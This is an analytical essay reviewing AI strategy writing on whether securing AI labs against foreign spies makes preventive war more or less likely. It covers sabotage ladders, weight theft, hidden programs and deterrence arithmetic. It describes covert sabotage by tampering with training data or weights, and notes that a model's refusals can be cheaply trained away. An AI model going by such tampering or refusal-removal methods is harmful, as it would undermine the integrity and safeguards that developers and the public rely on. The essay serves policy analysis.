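If an AI company shuts out a rival government's spies, that government knows less about the company's progress and the danger it poses, can't catch up by stealing its models and can't quietly slow its work through sabotage. Any of these losses might make bombing look more attractive. Writers on AI strategy disagree about which of them matter, and about whether one nuclear power would attack another over AI at all.

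### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal that relies on rivals observing each other's AI programs is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, other great powers would disable the project before it succeeded. They would fear that the state could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. A government that expects to be sabotaged has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.

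They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. On the lowest rung, spies read the staff's messages and break into their phones. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. The victim may not notice, because training is unpredictable even without interference. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

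Watching the rival shows a government what to sabotage. It also helps the government tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers, so that it doesn't attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage among the things that would make the standoff more stable, but they don't want governments to rely on spies alone to identify dangerous projects. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules.

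They put the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying. Wildeford and Delaney criticized the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in April 2025. A commenter who defended it gave a reason for ranking theft this way, which is that stealing the leader's weights narrows its lead, much as damaging its model would. Secretly copying a rival's best model is therefore a mild attack in this scheme, even if the thief only wants to examine it.

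*Superintelligence Strategy* also urges companies to protect their weights, but mainly from terrorists and small pariah states. Its authors think threats can restrain great powers but are less reliable against these groups, which must therefore never get the technology. They don't want great powers to make their AI projects invulnerable to each other. They warn that even rumors of a fortified data center could frighten a rival, and they suggest that governments agree not to build one, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

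Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this requires security strong enough to stop thieves who don't work for a state, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and favor an international halt to frontier AI development.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney advises supporters of the sabotage proposal not to aim for level 5 security. At level 5, the top of the scale, a company could keep out the best-equipped states even if breaking in were their highest priority. With weaker security, rivals could see more and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need for missiles. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and doubt that quick fixes could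 get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

Delaney's advice comes close to recommending that companies stay vulnerable to foreign spies, and it would be hard to follow. A company can't leave a weakness that only China can use. North Korea, which Hendrycks and colleagues note has stolen billions through hacking, might well get in too, and it is the kind of state they want to keep out. The weakness may not last anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a future project could use many AI systems to find and fix its security flaws, until even a determined state had trouble breaking in.

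### Could close watching make things worse?

In a 2025 response to the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, argued that watching a rival closely could itself be destabilizing. No obvious event marks the point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable, so each side would have to keep looking for it. They predicted that each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and would often misread what it saw. Mazarr later quoted this passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

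The Soviet RYaN program is some evidence for this, since KGB officers ordered to look for signs of a Western attack reported finding them. But the danger depends on what a government plans to do with the reports. A false alarm is much more dangerous if the government has promised to sabotage its rival once the rival reaches a certain point than if it only wants to follow the rival's progress. The RAND criticism therefore applies more strongly to spying that supports a threat of attack than to spying in general.

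Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on their proposal. In September 2025 they denied that the point at which a state would attack is hopelessly vague. They would draw the line at AI systems that design their successors without human help, though they don't think the line has to be exact. American generals, they argue, have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. If all else failed, they say, a mild act of sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far. But the rival might just as easily take the sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

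Hendrycks and Khoja's reply includes perhaps the most direct published claim that shutting spies out could cause a war. They write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They make this claim in one sentence and don't argue for it. It is plausible, because Russia has few other ways to keep up. But Russia's motive would be that it could no longer steal or sabotage, and it could attack for that reason even if it knew exactly how far behind it was.

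Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival fortified its program and dismissed every demand for openness and negotiation, other states would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. That inference would be risky. Companies protect their models from criminals and competitors too, and a government may refuse inspection because it is weak. American officials wrongly took Iraq's secrecy as proof that it was hiding weapons.

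Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. His plan also calls for the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and an AI industry that could survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would give either side a reason to panic. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

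Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI program, but he also wants to make the American program more resilient, in part by hiding and dispersing pieces of it. If China followed the same plan, each country would be hiding what the other most wanted to see.

### How likely is an attack?

None of these writers estimates how much the risk of an attack would change with better security, and their views of the overall risk differ widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper. The newsletter Import AI summarized its answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may therefore make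 them more willing to attack, and a well-placed spy could teach them this.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a threat to attack American AI projects would be believable. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Even a cyberattack could carry that risk, since the first Trump administration said in 2018 that the United States might respond to a damaging enough one with nuclear weapons. An attack might also achieve little, because the United States could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. And if American AI advanced in many small steps, China's leaders might not think any single step was worth a war.

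Delaney later put numbers on a similar argument:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence. The first two give a 42 percent chance of a serious Chinese attack. Delaney counts hacking, cutting cables and assassinating researchers as serious attacks, and thinks missiles are much less likely than cyberattacks. These numbers are one person's judgment about events with no close precedent.

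Delaney's reasons suggest that better security could raise or lower the risk of an attack. Spies would help China notice that the United States was pulling ahead, which supports the 70 percent figure. Stolen weights might let China stay close behind, giving it less reason to attack, although Delaney notes that China might lack the chips to compete even if it had a copy of the best American model. If, for example, tight security cut the chance that China saw the danger from 70 to 50 percent but raised the chance that it would then attack from 60 to 80 percent, the overall risk of an attack would fall only from 42 to 40 percent.

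*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

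They would worry more if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to avoid falling permanently under the rival's power. They also fear that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

This condition weakens the argument that spying keeps the peace. Outsiders might not be able to tell that a company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves quickly, but a good spy could. In that case, keeping the spy out would prolong the complacency that Rendall and his co-authors think makes preventive war less likely. On present evidence, a strike on a nuclear power's AI program looks unlikely whether or not its companies are secure, mainly because the attacker would have a great deal to lose.

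### The case for protecting weights

People who want much tighter security mostly worry that a rival will steal a model. If a spy copies a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models begin to speed up progress, the rival can put its own copies to work, and a lead of a year or more may disappear at once. Both countries then have to rush, with no time left for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known advocates of stronger security. In a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he worries about losing to China rather than about what a frightened China might do. He says that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world will be at stake.

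In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks that companies can't practically protect everything, but that they could protect the weights of their most important models. An algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence or two, which an employee can remember and repeat. But the weights of a large model take up terabytes, and almost nobody at the company needs to handle them directly. A company could keep them in a heavily guarded data center, limit what passes through its cables, and require several people to approve any transfer.

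A model's weights are far larger than a report on what the model can do. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. If a data center let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying to get them all, while a one-megabyte report would get out in a second.

Brundage's essay is about cost and feasibility and doesn't really address a rival's fear. It mentions only in passing that a pessimist about security might think something like mutually assured destruction may be the best anyone can hope for. Brundage has warned about unrestrained AI competition elsewhere, including in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, so this essay doesn't fully show how Brundage sees the danger. The plan would still leave a rival with a good deal to see, since spies might learn about test results, methods and schedules even if they couldn't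 take the model.

### Protecting weights without hiding the program

People often use "security" to mean both guarding a model's weights and hiding an AI program, but the two affect a rival differently. A developer can closely guard its weights, which limits what a rival can take, while its data centers stay visible from space, its customers use its models and its test results are public. A government that hides a program limits what a rival can know about whether the program exists or how large it is.

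The earlier example of a government considering a strike shows how the two combine. The government loses 30 if it strikes and 100 if its rival makes a hostile breakthrough. Suppose that a stolen copy of the rival's model would cut the second loss to 50, because the government wouldn't be so far behind. Suppose also that the government puts the chance of a hostile breakthrough at 20 percent if it can see the program and 50 percent if it can't. It strikes if its expected loss from waiting is more than 30.

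| | The government can steal the weights | The government can't steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Program visible | Waiting costs 10, so it waits | Waiting costs 20, so it waits |
| Program hidden | Waiting costs 25, so it waits | Waiting costs 50, so it strikes |

In this example, the government attacks only if the developer both locks up the weights and hides the program. This result depends on the program being less dangerous than the government would fear if it couldn't see it. If the government could see the program and correctly put the danger at 40 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be 20 with a stolen copy and 40 without one. Locking up the weights would then be enough to cause a strike, even if the developer was open about everything else. The table also leaves out the risk that the victim of the theft might attack.

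Hiding a program can work if nobody suspects it exists, but a government that does suspect a hidden program may attack the wrong place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that considers firing missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI there, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. They think this danger would grow if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, because missiles would then be the only way left to threaten them.

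Barnett and Scher suggest that governments agree early on not to hide AI development, so that other states could notice a secret project and respond before it finished. For example, governments could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines and track where AI chips are. They could do this and still protect model weights very strongly.

The Cold War's hardened missile silos are a rough precedent, since the other side could count them but not easily destroy them. But a rival that could see every AI data center might still fear that someone inside one had found a better algorithm, the kind of progress Arnold thought governments would miss.

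### What a rival would have to take on trust

A rival that can see a program but can't take its models has to rely partly on promises about how their owner will use them. Patell and Guest doubt such promises because a state's power and aims may both change, but they consider whether the United States could make its promises more believable. For instance, it could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow another government. A foreign government would then have to believe that the systems it knew about would refuse, and that there were no powerful systems it didn't know about.

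A stolen copy of the weights would help a little with the first question. The foreign government could ask the model to plan an attack on another country and see whether it refused. But anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away, so the Americans might be running a second version that doesn't refuse. The government couldn't use the copy to answer the second question, or to find out whether the model would help to build a more obedient successor.

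The United States also could not prove its good intentions just by spending a lot of money on reassurance. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one by delaying a war until it was strong enough to win, so it would be willing to spend as much. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about an arrangement in which the United States hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than world domination, which would be a hard condition to meet.

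They also cite research on how Chinese military experts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The experts consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. A Chinese official might therefore see an American company's tighter security as a decision by Washington, even if the company was only worried about competitors.

### A secret that everyone knows about

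A rival may also know that a capability exists without knowing exactly what it is. Suppose two American AI companies announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that many governments use. The companies told the US government the details, but publicly said only that a newer set of algorithms was safe.

A Chinese official couldn't learn from such an announcement which algorithms were weak or whether American agencies were already reading Chinese messages. A government that plans for the worst would assume the agencies were reading them.

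But the companies would have secured their models and methods without hiding that they had found weaknesses. China might still worry, but if it believed the companies, it could move its networks to the newer algorithms to protect them. It would also have reason to think that its own developers might soon find the same weaknesses, since two American companies had done so separately.

A spy inside either company could settle some of the official's doubts by finding out which algorithms were weak. But China could use the same information to attack American networks before the Americans had finished fixing those weaknesses.

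Even without a spy, China would have little reason to bomb the companies' data centers over this secret. Breaking codes wouldn't give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and bombing couldn't take the discovery away because the U.S. government would already have it.
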